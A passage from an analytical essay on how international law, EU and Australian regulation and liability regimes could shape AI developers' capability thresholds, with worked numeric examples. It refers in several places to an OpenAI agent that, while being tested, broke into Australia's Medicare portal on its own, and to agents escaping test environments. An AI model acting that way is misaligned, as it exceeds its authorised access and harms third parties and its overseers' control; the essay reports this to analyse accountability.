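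*Pulp Mills* (2010) shows how limited a remedy a country may get if it sues over cross-border harm. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on their shared river without first informing the river's joint commission. The ICJ agreed, and added that general international law requires an environmental assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. But Argentina hadn't proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully, and the mill stayed open. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, notes that the Court considered a declaration of Uruguay's procedural breach to be a sufficient remedy.

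In 2015 the ICJ decided two joined cases about another river, the San Juan, which belongs to Nicaragua. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, Costa Rica won a right to compensation because Nicaragua had dug channels and stationed troops on Costa Rican territory. *Nicaragua v. Costa Rica* ended more like *Pulp Mills*. Costa Rica had built a road along the river without a proper assessment, but soil from the road made up at most 2% of the river's sediment, and the Court found no significant harm. Nicaragua got only a declaration that Costa Rica should have carried out an assessment. The more useful part of the judgment, which covers both cases, is the order of steps it requires. A state must first check whether a project risks significant harm to another country. If so, it must carry out a full assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify the other country and consult it.

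In July 2025 the ICJ applied the duty to greenhouse gases in a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, not only to the countries their emissions hurt most. A state may also breach it by regulating private companies inadequately, according to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025). The opinion isn't binding, but Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* calls it an authoritative interpretation of the law.

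The climate opinion helps the case for covering AI, because it shows that the rule can apply to a diffuse, worldwide danger as well as to a smelter beside a border. But the opinion concerns environmental damage, which doesn't include harms such as a stolen pension or a hacked ministry.

### The 2001 articles

The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, tried to turn the rule into a procedure in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. They have never become a treaty. Some restate duties that courts recognise, and others are closer to proposals. The Commission dealt with compensation separately, in principles it adopted in 2006.

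In the articles, risk combines how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. The articles cover both a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" and a high probability of significant harm. Significant harm must be more than detectable, but it needn't be serious. The articles would therefore cover a 1% chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic, but probably not a 1% chance that it will deface a foreign website.

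The home state, which the Commission calls the state of origin, must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. The Commission expects the care of "a good Government", with more care for more hazardous activities. It expects less of poor states than of rich ones. A state must also keep up with technological change, so care that was adequate for GPT-4 may be inadequate for Astra.

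A government can't excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own laws. The Commission cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States complained that Britain had let warships for the Confederacy leave its ports. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments usually take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". The arbitrators leaned towards the American view and objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to amend its laws if they were insufficient. An affected state could use this argument against an American government that says it has no power to stop a release.

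The more specific articles set out what the home state should do before and after it allows an activity. Compared with these duties, American practice on frontier models is thin:

| Article | Duty of the home state | American practice on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Require approval in advance, and again for major changes | No general approval requirement |
| 7 | Base the approval on an assessment of possible harm abroad | Government testing is voluntary and concentrates on national security |
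| 8 | Send that assessment to the states likely to be affected, and wait up to six months for their reply | No equivalent duty |
| 9 and 10 | Consult those states on request and seek a fair balance of interests | No equivalent duty |
| 12 | Keep sharing information while the activity continues | Largely at the discretion of companies and officials |
| 15 | Not discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury in access to courts | Foreigners can sue, but judges give less weight to their choice of an American court |

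The affected state has no veto. If consultations fail, the home state may go ahead, as long as it takes the other state's interests into account. It may also withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, though it must share as much as it can. This exception could remove much of the duty to inform in AI, where the American threshold for cyberattack capability is secret.

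### Applying the articles to a model

If the United States had followed the articles for Astra, it would have needed an assessment of the danger to other countries once OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. For a model sold worldwide, that means nearly every other country. The government would then have sent out the assessment, perhaps through an international organisation, as the Commission suggests when many states are involved, and waited up to six months before deciding. In fact, OpenAI began the rollout 27 days after its announcement.

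The developer could lose much of its lead during a six-month delay, and foreign users who might need the model for defence would not have it. But six months is the maximum, and the government could have started the process while OpenAI was still training the model. The Commission also wants states to review activities that were safe when they began but later became dangerous. A model whose users discover a new way around its safeguards fits that description well.

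Article 15 would matter most to victims. The rule in *Piper v. Reyno*, which gives less weight to a foreigner's choice of an American court, is at least close to the discrimination that the article prohibits. American judges could reply that they are measuring convenience rather than punishing foreigners, but that is harder to accept when the lawyers, engineers and records are all in California. Still, Article 15 only entitles foreigners to the same treatment as Americans, so it doesn't help them if American law makes it too hard for anybody to win against an AI developer.

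### Physical consequences

The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude damage from economic and monetary policy, such as a change in interest rates that hurts a neighbouring country's exporters. It wanted to keep the topic manageable and was not thinking about software.

An engineered pathogen is physical, and so is an explosion caused by tampering with a refinery's controls. But the Commission also requires the harm to result from the nature of the activity itself. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger of an accidental explosion but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war, because stockpiling weapons doesn't entail using them.

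A model with dangerous abilities is somewhat like the stockpile. If a terrorist uses it to design a pathogen, the home state can argue that this, like a war, falls outside the articles. If the model's own agents break into a foreign hospital and disable its equipment, this is more like the accidental explosion. On this reading, the articles fit loss of control fairly well and misuse badly, although most capability thresholds are meant to prevent misuse. A critic could answer that misuse of a widely released model is so predictable that it is part of the nature of the activity. This seems right for a model whose weights anyone can download, but less so for one that only vetted hospitals can use.

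The Medicare intrusion would be a hard case even though the agent was acting on its own. If the test file the agent left on the server counts as a physical change, then so does almost everything else, including the bank transfers that the Commission meant to exclude.

This limit applies to the 2001 articles, but not necessarily to the no-harm rule as a whole. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ asked what Albania knew about the mines and whether it gave a warning, not whether the mines were the physical consequence of an Albanian industry. A country hurt by AI misuse would therefore do better to rely on *Corfu Channel* than on the articles, but it would have to show that the home state knew about the danger.

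### What a state should have known

Under the articles, a home state isn't responsible for consequences that a properly informed observer would not have foreseen at the time. The state must make a continuing effort to find out which activities are dangerous, so it can't avoid responsibility by failing to look.

Dangerous-capability evaluations make it hard for a state to claim that it didn't know about a risk. Once OpenAI had publicly designated Astra as Critical, the American government could hardly claim that a serious cyberattack with Astra was unforeseeable. But this favors states whose developers test little, because careful, published tests give foreign governments evidence against the developer's home state. In principle, the duty to investigate should remove most of this advantage, but a court would find it much easier to read a system card than to work out what a missing one would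 have contained.

Pemmaraju, who guided the articles through their final years of drafting, recalls a related worry among developing countries. After Bhopal, they didn't want to be held responsible for dangers that only a foreign company understood. The United States is in a different position from India in the 1980s because it is home to the AI developers, has its own experts and could order tests. A country that only hosts a foreign company's data centre would have a better excuse for not understanding the dangers.

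In *Corfu Channel*, the mines lay in one channel, and Albania could have told the ships to stay out of it. The American government, by contrast, may know that some criminal will eventually misuse a model without knowing who, where or when. If the case requires knowledge of a specific threat, it can support a duty to warn Australia about a break-in, but not a duty to set a stricter capability threshold.

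### Private companies and foreign criminals

The developer is usually a private company, but the no-harm rule concerns the government's own failure to supervise, so nobody has to show that OpenAI, for example, acted on behalf of the American government. Under the articles, a state meets its duty regarding private operators by setting up suitable rules and applying them. The Commission cites a 1986 fire at a warehouse owned by the Swiss company Sandoz, which poisoned the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had lacked due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

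It is harder to say which state should have supervised whom. A developer in San Francisco might train a model that a criminal in Manila uses, through a server in Dublin, to attack a hospital in Nairobi. The attack comes from the Philippines, so the Philippine government has a duty to act if it knows about it. But the United States had jurisdiction over the model's training and release. In the Commission's view, when several states have jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply, so the United States could be responsible even if the Philippines is too. The United States would probably reply that the hazardous activity was the attack, and that it had no control over what happened in Manila.

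### Due diligence in cyberspace

States have argued about such cases for more than a decade, because ordinary cyberattacks raise the same problem. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts that involve information technology. The wording comes close to *Corfu Channel*, but the experts listed it as a voluntary norm. Governments have since disagreed about whether a binding duty also exists.

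| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Due diligence binds states in cyberspace | France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Estonia, Finland and, in a common position of 2024, the African Union |
| No binding rule established | The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand |

The dispute is mainly about whether the rule needs separate proof before it applies online. The sceptical governments look for evidence that states behave online as if the rule bound them, and find too little. Britain also reasons that states wouldn't have called the norm voluntary if they already considered it law. The other side replies that the rule in *Corfu Channel* is general and applies to new technology unless states agree on an exception. Nobody demanded separate proof, for example, that the ban on aggression applies to drones. The second position seems to fit better with how international law usually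 treats new technology, but custom depends on what states accept, and some of the most important states don't accept this position.

Self-interest may influence these positions. Most frontier developers are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain. The African Union's members have few developers and many people who could be harmed. But France supports the rule even though it has a frontier developer, and New Zealand, which has none, remains unconvinced. Britain is sceptical even though it won the *Corfu Channel* case.

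Even the supporters mostly have a modest duty in mind. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, says that a state must take feasible steps to end operations from its territory that seriously harm other states' rights. Most of the experts rejected a general duty to prevent attacks that haven't begun. Capability thresholds are meant to prevent such attacks, so even if the supporters' view were accepted, it would still be unclear whether a home state must have strict thresholds.

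The Medicare case shows how little this version may require. OpenAI took weeks to discover the intrusion, and nothing public suggests that the American government knew earlier, so the United States couldn't have ended the operation while it was under way. A duty modelled on the 2001 articles would have applied sooner, when OpenAI was testing agents, without the usual safeguards, on computers connected to the rest of the world. An affected state would like to combine environmental law's forward-looking duty with cyber law's broad coverage. Home states can object that each has limits that make it tolerable, and that nobody has agreed to a rule without either set of limits.

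### Proof and courts

The Trail arbitrators were dealing with one smelter and one gas, which they had instruments to measure, and they still rejected most of the American claim. A country harmed by AI may have to prove which model the attacker used, that the model made a difference, and that better supervision would have prevented the harm. If the attacker could have used a rival's model just as easily, the home state will argue that its leniency made no difference.

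The ICJ has been strict about this last step. In 2007 it found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because it couldn't conclude with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted the killing. In the climate opinion, the Court accepted that causation is harder to show for climate damage than for local pollution, but still required a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the injury.

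*Corfu Channel* makes proof somewhat easier for victims. Britain could not search Albanian files, so the Court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Kenya would be in the same position as Britain if the logs were on servers in California. Proof is also easier when the developer's own agents do the damage. OpenAI's records could show what its agent did inside the Medicare portal, whereas scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began.

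A country with good evidence also needs a court that can hear its case. The ICJ can decide a case only if both states have consented, either for that dispute or in advance. Kenya has accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance for many kinds of dispute. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, during a case brought by Nicaragua, and China has no general acceptance in force. The Trail case went to arbitration only because Canada agreed. Even a country that wins may wait a long time to be paid. The ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain in 1949, and Albania didn't pay until the 1990s.

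An advisory opinion doesn't require consent. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with about 300,000 people, led the campaign for the climate opinion, and a group of affected states could ask the General Assembly to put a similar question about AI. The opinion wouldn't be binding, and the climate opinion took almost 28 months from request to delivery. A frontier model can go from the most capable in the world to obsolete in that time. But an opinion on how much care a home state owes would still be useful by then, unlike a lawsuit about a particular model.

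### Must states already regulate catastrophic AI risk?

A different legal argument avoids some of these difficulties. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under it, states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay could have irreversible consequences. They say that this principle and the right to life in human rights treaties together require governments to regulate AI before anyone has established how large the danger is.

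The argument doesn't depend on smoke, borders or physical consequences, and a state can't rebut it by saying that experts disagree about the probability. It is also consistent with how several companies have added safeguards when they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability.

However, both of its foundations, precaution and the right to life, are open to dispute. Many treaties include precaution, and the International Law Commission treats it as relevant to due diligence. But the ICJ has not declared it a binding rule of general law, and the United States has long preferred to call it an "approach". The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United Nations committee that monitors it thinks a state must also protect people abroad whose lives its activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States rejects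 this and applies the treaty only to people within its territory, while China has signed but never ratified it.

The dispute over whether the treaty covers people abroad hardly matters for extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Americans too, and the American government would owe the duty to its own population. But even a selfish government already has every reason to be strict about that risk. If Kenyans suffered most of the harm, as with a wave of fraud in Swahili, the extinction argument would not apply, and the American government's duty would depend on whether the treaty covers people abroad. Druzin and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where national and global interests diverge least.

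It is also unclear how much regulation would be enough. A government could point to California's transparency law, the voluntary testing and the prosecution of hackers, and claim that it has taken precautions. Under the Rio Declaration, precaution requires only "cost-effective" measures. These steps may already satisfy a duty to regulate, but a duty to regulate well requires someone to decide how likely a danger must be before a government has to act, and neither precaution nor the right to life sets that probability.

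### The direction of the law

In August 2025 the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars and judges, adopted *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, a resolution on damage to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere. The resolution does not address AI, and it defines the environment in terms of water, air, soil, plants and animals, so it can be cited in a dispute about AI only by analogy.

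The analogy is encouraging for affected states in some respects. The Institute wants an assessment as soon as there are "plausible indications" of possible harm, which is a low bar. It expects states to supervise private operators and enforce their rules with adequate vigilance. Serious or irreversible dangers call for precaution. Any state may complain about a breach, even one that has suffered no damage. A similar right for AI would let Germany or Japan object on behalf of a country that is too dependent on American aid or technology to complain.

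The 2001 articles left these areas largely uncovered, and the Institute has tried to fill that gap. It could in theory do the same for digital harm. But the law is expanding cautiously. The resolution extends the rule further into the sea and the air, though the rule is still about the environment. The Institute's members aren't legislators, and they describe their task partly as the "progressive development" of the law, which means going beyond what states have already accepted.

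### The no-harm rule and the global optimum

Even if the no-harm rule clearly covered AI and every state obeyed it, national thresholds wouldn't necessarily match the global optimum. The rule protects each state from significant harm by another. Under the articles, the states involved should then balance their interests fairly. Neither duty requires states to minimise the total loss to the world.

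The difference is visible in the earlier example, where the global optimum was 1% and the home state's selfish choice was 10.8%. A false negative caused a loss of 99 and a false positive a loss of 1. The home state bore 5% of the loss from a false negative, so the other 94.05 fell abroad.

Suppose first that a court simply limits the expected harm a state may impose on others to 0.5. The home state would then have to designate the model when the probability of danger multiplied by 94.05 exceeds 0.5, which happens at a probability of 0.53%. This threshold doesn't depend on the model's value. If the model were ten times as useful, the global optimum would rise to 9.2%, but the court's threshold would remain 0.53%.

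One factor in Article 10's fair balancing is how valuable the activity is to the home state compared with the harm it might do to the affected state. If a court compared only these two quantities, it would weigh the home state's 60% of the benefit against the affected state's 95% of the harm, leaving out the harm at home and the benefit abroad. The threshold would then be 0.6/(0.6 + 94.05), or 0.63%. The list of factors is open, so the states could add the two missing quantities and arrive at 1%, but the articles don't require them to.

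The result is very different if the home state balances its interests against one country at a time. For a country that would bear 3% of the harm, the expected loss from a dangerous model is 2.97. The home state's gain from a harmless one is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6/(0.6 + 2.97), or 16.8%, which is more lenient than the selfish choice. The home state could consult every affected country fairly, strike an equitable balance with each, and still be far too lenient, because it would never add their losses together.

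| How the home state decides | Threshold if a false positive costs 1 | Threshold if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Global optimum | 1% | 9.2% |
| Its own interests only | 10.8% | 55% |
| Fixed limit of 0.5 on expected harm abroad | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| Its benefit against the harm to all other countries | 0.63% | 6.0% |
| Its benefit against the harm to one country with 3% | 16.8% | 67% |

A court wouldn't use numbers like these, and the Commission deliberately gave its factors no weights. The special rapporteur who drafted the articles also maintained, in an International Law Commission document, that balancing interests doesn't reduce the duty of due diligence. On that view, some precautions are compulsory however valuable the model is, and the states negotiate only over further precautions. This would make the most lenient results in the table less likely. It would also move the rule further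 from cost-benefit analysis, in which no precaution is compulsory if its costs exceed its benefits.

Another difference from the global optimum is that the no-harm rule covers only significant harm. A model might enable small frauds in 190 countries, with the loss in each too small to count as significant. If the test applies to each country separately, no state has a claim, even though the total loss may be large and the global optimum takes all of it into account. The rule also does not cover a model that would hurt only the home state's own people, but the home state already has a strong reason to act in that case.

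The rule can also be too lenient on developers. The Commission thinks prevention shouldn't cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable. This may be the wrong consideration for a dangerous model. If adequate safeguards would cost more than the model can earn, and the expected harm without them is larger still, the world loses least if the developer doesn't release it. Under the rule, a poor home state also owes less care than a rich one, though a pandemic would do the world the same harm wherever the developer was based.

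Payments from affected states can bring the two standards closer. Under Article 10, states also consider how much each is prepared to contribute to prevention. If affected states help to pay, it may be reasonable to expect the home state to take costlier precautions. In the example, other countries could offer the home state more than it would lose from a stricter threshold and still benefit overall. But the articles start from the principle that the operator or the home state bears the basic cost, and few people would think it fair to make Kenya pay for protection from a Californian company.

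If the home state considers all affected countries together, the difference between the no-harm rule and the global optimum matters less than the difference between either of them and selfishness. In the first column, moving from 10.8% under selfishness to 0.63% under the no-harm rule overshoots the global optimum by less than half a percentage point, and no regulator can estimate a model's danger that precisely. The condition is important because diplomats are used to consultation between two governments, as in the river cases, and that version of the rule would help least with a model released everywhere at once.

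## Rules and compensation claims by the countries that are harmed

No international court can hear a claim under the no-harm rule unless the home state agrees, but an affected state can use its own laws without that consent. It can set conditions for selling a model there, fine a foreign developer, or let victims sue the developer. How far these measures move a threshold depends on how much they add to the developer's expected loss from clearing a dangerous model.

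In the earlier example, a false negative caused the world a loss of 99 and a false positive caused a loss of 1. The developer expected to pay only about 1.44 of the 99 but to bear 0.5 of the 1, so its decision threshold was 0.5/(0.5 + 1.44), or 26%, instead of 1%.

### How one market can change a model sold everywhere

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply many European Union rules outside the EU. Suppose a developer would make a profit of 100 from a model worldwide, and a government demands a safeguard that costs a tenth of the profit wherever the developer uses it. The developer could add the safeguard everywhere, make a separate version for that government's market, or leave the market.

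| Market's share of profit | Cost of keeping a separate version | Loss if safeguard is everywhere | Loss if safeguard is only there | Loss from leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 10 | 14 | 20 | Everywhere |
| 20% | 1 | 10 | 3 | 20 | Only there |
| 2% | 12 | 10 | 12.2 | 2 | Leave |

The first row applies to protections that a developer trains into the model, so a European rule would also protect people in Nairobi. The second row applies to protections that a company can switch on country by country, such as warnings to victims.

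When a safeguard costs a developer less than the market is worth, the regulator's threshold replaces the developer's. But a developer would give up a market worth 20 rather than take a precaution that costs more than 20. Europe could probably get better monitoring or more reliable refusals this way, but it couldn't make a developer withhold a valuable model from the whole world.

### What the European Union has done with its powers

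The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, wherever the developers are based. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Anthropic's full-year revenue were only twice its first-half revenue, 3% of it would be nearly $1 billion, more than 300 times the largest penalty under New York's law.

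Even so, a fine lowers the threshold less than one might expect. If the developer in the example were certain to lose 0.2 in fines and European sales after clearing a dangerous model, its threshold would fall only from 26% to 23%. Fines depend on the developer's revenue, and the damage can be far larger than that revenue.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had since changed.

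Developers must report such incidents to the Commission, and both companies had done so. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that information requests always come first and that investigations may follow. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or ban. Four months is too short to judge this as weakness, but a developer making decisions in 2026 had little evidence that the Commission would ever use its stronger powers.

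The Act may also fail to cover the incidents that prompted the questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers say the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission can act against a model sold to Europeans but not against an unreleased one that breaks into a European server.

The Commission also depends on what developers tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results itself, then carry out evaluations, impose fines and order removal from the market where necessary.

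### Australia's plans

On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced new rules for AI companies, after a government review of the Medicare breach. His government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but several are only that officials consider something. None of the changes has become law yet.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties" | Government policy; bill due in 2027 |
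| Mandatory reports of incidents | Government policy; deadlines and details not settled |
| Independent evaluation of frontier models | Government policy; the AI Safety Institute would do the testing |
| Criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules | Under consideration |
| Offence of failing to prevent harm by a model | Under consideration |
| Evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers | Recommended by a parliamentary committee |

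CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* confirms the plan for mandatory reports and the timetable. On reporting, Albanese went further than the review, whose third recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reports, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes. One duty still under discussion, to maintain security controls at every stage of development, could cover the testing that lawyers think the European Act leaves out.

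Nobody can fine a developer for an intrusion that stays secret, so reports raise the developer's expected loss. But a company may be reporting evidence against itself, which discourages honesty. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee therefore wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it had to disclose, although they could still investigate independently. That would probably bring in more reports but weaken the penalty for each incident.

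According to wording quoted in Information Age, the possible new offence would apply when a company develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia and Britain already have similar offences for companies whose staff or agents pay bribes. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that an executive intended the harm, which suits cases where an AI agent acted on its own. A careful developer would have a defence, so the threshold for the offence would depend largely on what a court considered reasonable.

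The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run the companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. Those people would then face greater personal consequences for a mistake, but Australia would need American cooperation to arrest anyone in California. OpenAI has not been prosecuted, but a gap in the law is not the only reason. The Australian police said they had not received a formal report of a crime or begun an investigation.

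Australia also has some influence over developers through its land and electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships for data centres of 612 megawatts in Sydney and 2.16 gigawatts in Queensland, and both projects were still waiting for approvals in September, according to The Standard. The government hopes to gain more access to companies and more influence over them if they also train models in Australia. The parliamentary committee suggests that companies training elsewhere could let institutes in other countries do the evaluations, but this needs those countries' help.

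### Withdrawal and retaliation

A developer can respond to a small country's demands by leaving. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia to avoid a law that would make it pay publishers, and restored it about a week later after the government agreed to change the bill. Canada passed a similar law, and Facebook's owner, Meta, has blocked news there since August 2023. A developer would find it harder to give up offering an AI model in a country than Facebook did to give up news, but a government whose hospitals and banks depended on the model would have more to fear from losing it.

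The home state may also retaliate. The Trump administration was already angry about Australia's social media rules before the Medicare breach became public. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The tax fell mainly on large American companies, as an AI safety law would.

A threat of this kind can easily outweigh the danger of the model. In the earlier example, an importing country with 3% of the harm and 1% of the benefit wanted to ban a model once the chance of danger reached 3.3%, assuming the ban would prevent only a tenth of the country's own harm. If the ban also brought tariffs that cost the country 0.1, a tenth of the worldwide cost of a false positive, the country should wait until the chance of danger reached 36%, even though the tariffs don't make the model any safer.

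Countries can reduce both problems by acting together. If six markets that each supply 2% of the developer's profit demand the same safeguard, leaving all of them costs the developer 12% of its profit, more than the 10% it would cost to comply everywhere. Retaliating against six countries also costs the United States more than retaliating against one.

### Singapore's law against foreign smoke

Singapore tried to deal with harm from abroad by making the foreign conduct illegal. Fires set to clear land in Indonesia, often for palm oil or paper, regularly send smoke to Singapore. The Transboundary Haze Pollution Act of 2014 makes it an offence for a company anywhere to cause or contribute to haze in Singapore. A court can fine the company up to S$100,000 for each day of haze, up to a total of S$2 million, and victims can sue for their losses.

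The act makes such cases much easier to prove. If there is haze in Singapore while land is burning abroad, and satellite or weather data indicate that the smoke is moving towards Singapore, the court presumes that the fire contributed to the haze. It also presumes that whoever owns or occupies the land is responsible, and the company then has to prove otherwise. An AI law could similarly presume that a developer's agent caused an intrusion if the traffic came from the developer's servers. The developer, which has the logs, would then have to show that its agent didn't cause it.

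Enforcement has been much weaker. During the severe haze of 2015, Singapore sent notices to six Indonesian companies and demanded information from Asia Pulp and Paper, a large paper group. When a director of one company failed to attend an interview, Singapore obtained a warrant that it could use if he returned to Singapore. Indonesia's environment minister objected and threatened to review cooperation with Singapore. No prosecution under the act became public over the next decade.

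Singapore needed Indonesian records to learn who controlled the land, and Indonesia was reluctant to share them. Malaysia considered a similar law but dropped the idea in 2023, partly because it expected the same difficulty with evidence. Several Singaporean supermarket chains acted faster than the courts, removing Asia Pulp and Paper's products from their shelves in October 2015.

The maximum fine is also tiny compared with the damage. The economist Euston Quah put Singapore's losses in 2015 at about S$1.8 billion, roughly 900 times the most a company could be fined. Civil claims have no such limit and could matter far more. If Singapore bore 1% of the harm in the AI example and its victims could recover all of it, the developer's expected payments would rise from 1.44 to 2.42 and its threshold would fall from 26% to 17%. The effect would be this large because the developer expects to pay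 so little to everyone else.

Haze is an imperfect comparison, however, because most of the harm occurs in the country where the fires burn. Shannon Koplitz and colleagues estimated in 2016 that smoke from the previous year's fires had caused about 100,000 early deaths, more than 90% of them in Indonesia. Indifference to foreigners therefore can't fully explain why the Indonesian government failed to stop the fires. Singapore would also find it easier to put pressure on an AI developer that has an office and customers in Singapore, because the developer could lose that business, whereas Singapore can't seize a plantation in Sumatra.

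### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Countries with nuclear power agreed on compensation rules before a major accident caused harm across borders. The main treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Under both, the operator of the plant pays whether or not it was careless, and victims can't sue anyone else, such as the company that designed the reactor. Operators must have insurance or other financial cover.

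Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear the claims. Those courts can't dismiss foreigners' claims in favour of a more convenient court, which would be an improvement for the families in *Piper v. Reyno*. They must also treat victims alike whatever their nationality or residence, and other member states must generally enforce the courts' judgments.

Tran (2026) reports in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that plant operators remain liable even after a terrorist attack, because they are supposed to protect the plant. A similar rule for AI would make developers pay when a criminal misuses their models, which ordinary negligence law often doesn't do.

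The weakness of the Paris system is how little money it guarantees. Tran describes three layers of cover: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country where the plant is, and €300 million from the member states together. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the plant's owner paid victims well over €50 billion, and the three layers would have covered less than 3% of that. The three amounts are minimums, though, and some countries, including Germany, set no limit on what the operator owes.

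A low cap can even make a company less careful than ordinary courts would. If an AI developer's liability stopped at 1% of the damage, about the proportion that €700 million would have covered at Fukushima, its loss from a false negative in the example would be 0.99 instead of 1.44, and its threshold would rise from 26% to 34%. The country's own layer of compensation would lower the home state's threshold, because the state has to pay for some damage abroad. But that layer would cover less than 1% of the damage, so the threshold would fall only from 10.8% to about 9.5%.

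Time limits also exclude some victims. Under the Paris Convention, property damage claims generally expire after ten years, while later amendments allow thirty years for injury claims. The treaties bind only the countries that join them. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and it paid nothing to the countries where the fallout landed. An affected state can't use this approach against the United States or China unless that country agrees to it.

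### The 2006 principles

The International Law Commission recommended something similar for dangerous activities in general. Under its 2006 principles, the companion to its 2001 articles on prevention, states should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims of cross-border damage. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance. If the money runs out, the home state should make sure more is available. Foreign victims should have remedies at least as good as those for domestic victims.

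If a home state did all this for AI without capping liability, its developers' thresholds would fall sharply. But the principles aren't binding, they allow limits on liability, and they cover only physical consequences, as the 2001 articles do. At present they add nothing to what a developer expects to pay, but they are a respectable model for a country writing its own compensation law.

### Compensation for harm from AI

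Tran argues that AI will probably need a combination of liability without fault, compensation funds, a rule about who pays, and insurance shared between countries. Tran doesn't propose a specific institution, partly because rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement unlikely. The paper is more useful for the problems it identifies with copying the nuclear treaties.

One question is who should pay. A nuclear plant has one operator, usually a large company, but harm from AI can involve several companies. In Tran's example, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American model with downloadable weights, and the chatbot gives bad advice. Making the local company pay is simpler, but that company may be small and unable to change the underlying model. Making the American developer pay puts the cost where the capability threshold is set, but the developer can't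 see what people do with the copies. For dangerous capabilities, making the developer pay seems better, since it could have kept the weights private.

A compensation fund can pay victims without a lawsuit. Covax, the programme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had one for people who suffered serious side effects. A similar fund for AI could help a victim in Laos who would never win a case in California. However, if every developer paid the same fixed contribution and victims lost the right to sue, clearing a dangerous model would cost a developer nothing extra. Fear of paying compensation would then never lead it to designate a model as dangerous, so its threshold would be 100%. To prevent harm as well as compensate for it, the fund would have to charge companies more if their models were more dangerous.

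The amount the developer has to pay makes an enormous difference in the example:

| What the developer pays for | Cost of a false negative to the developer | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed contribution | 0 | 100% |
| 1% of all damage | 0.99 | 34% |
| 10% of damage at home, 1% abroad | 1.44 | 26% |
| 10% of all damage | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| Half of all damage | 49.5 | 1% |
| All damage | 99 | 0.5% |

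Tran also worries that if governments promise to cover the largest losses, the public will pay for the damage while companies keep the profits. But without public money, the last two rows may be impossible to achieve in a catastrophe, because the developer would go bankrupt first. Required insurance would help somewhat, since an insurer has its own reasons to check a model before covering it, but no private insurer could pay for a pandemic.

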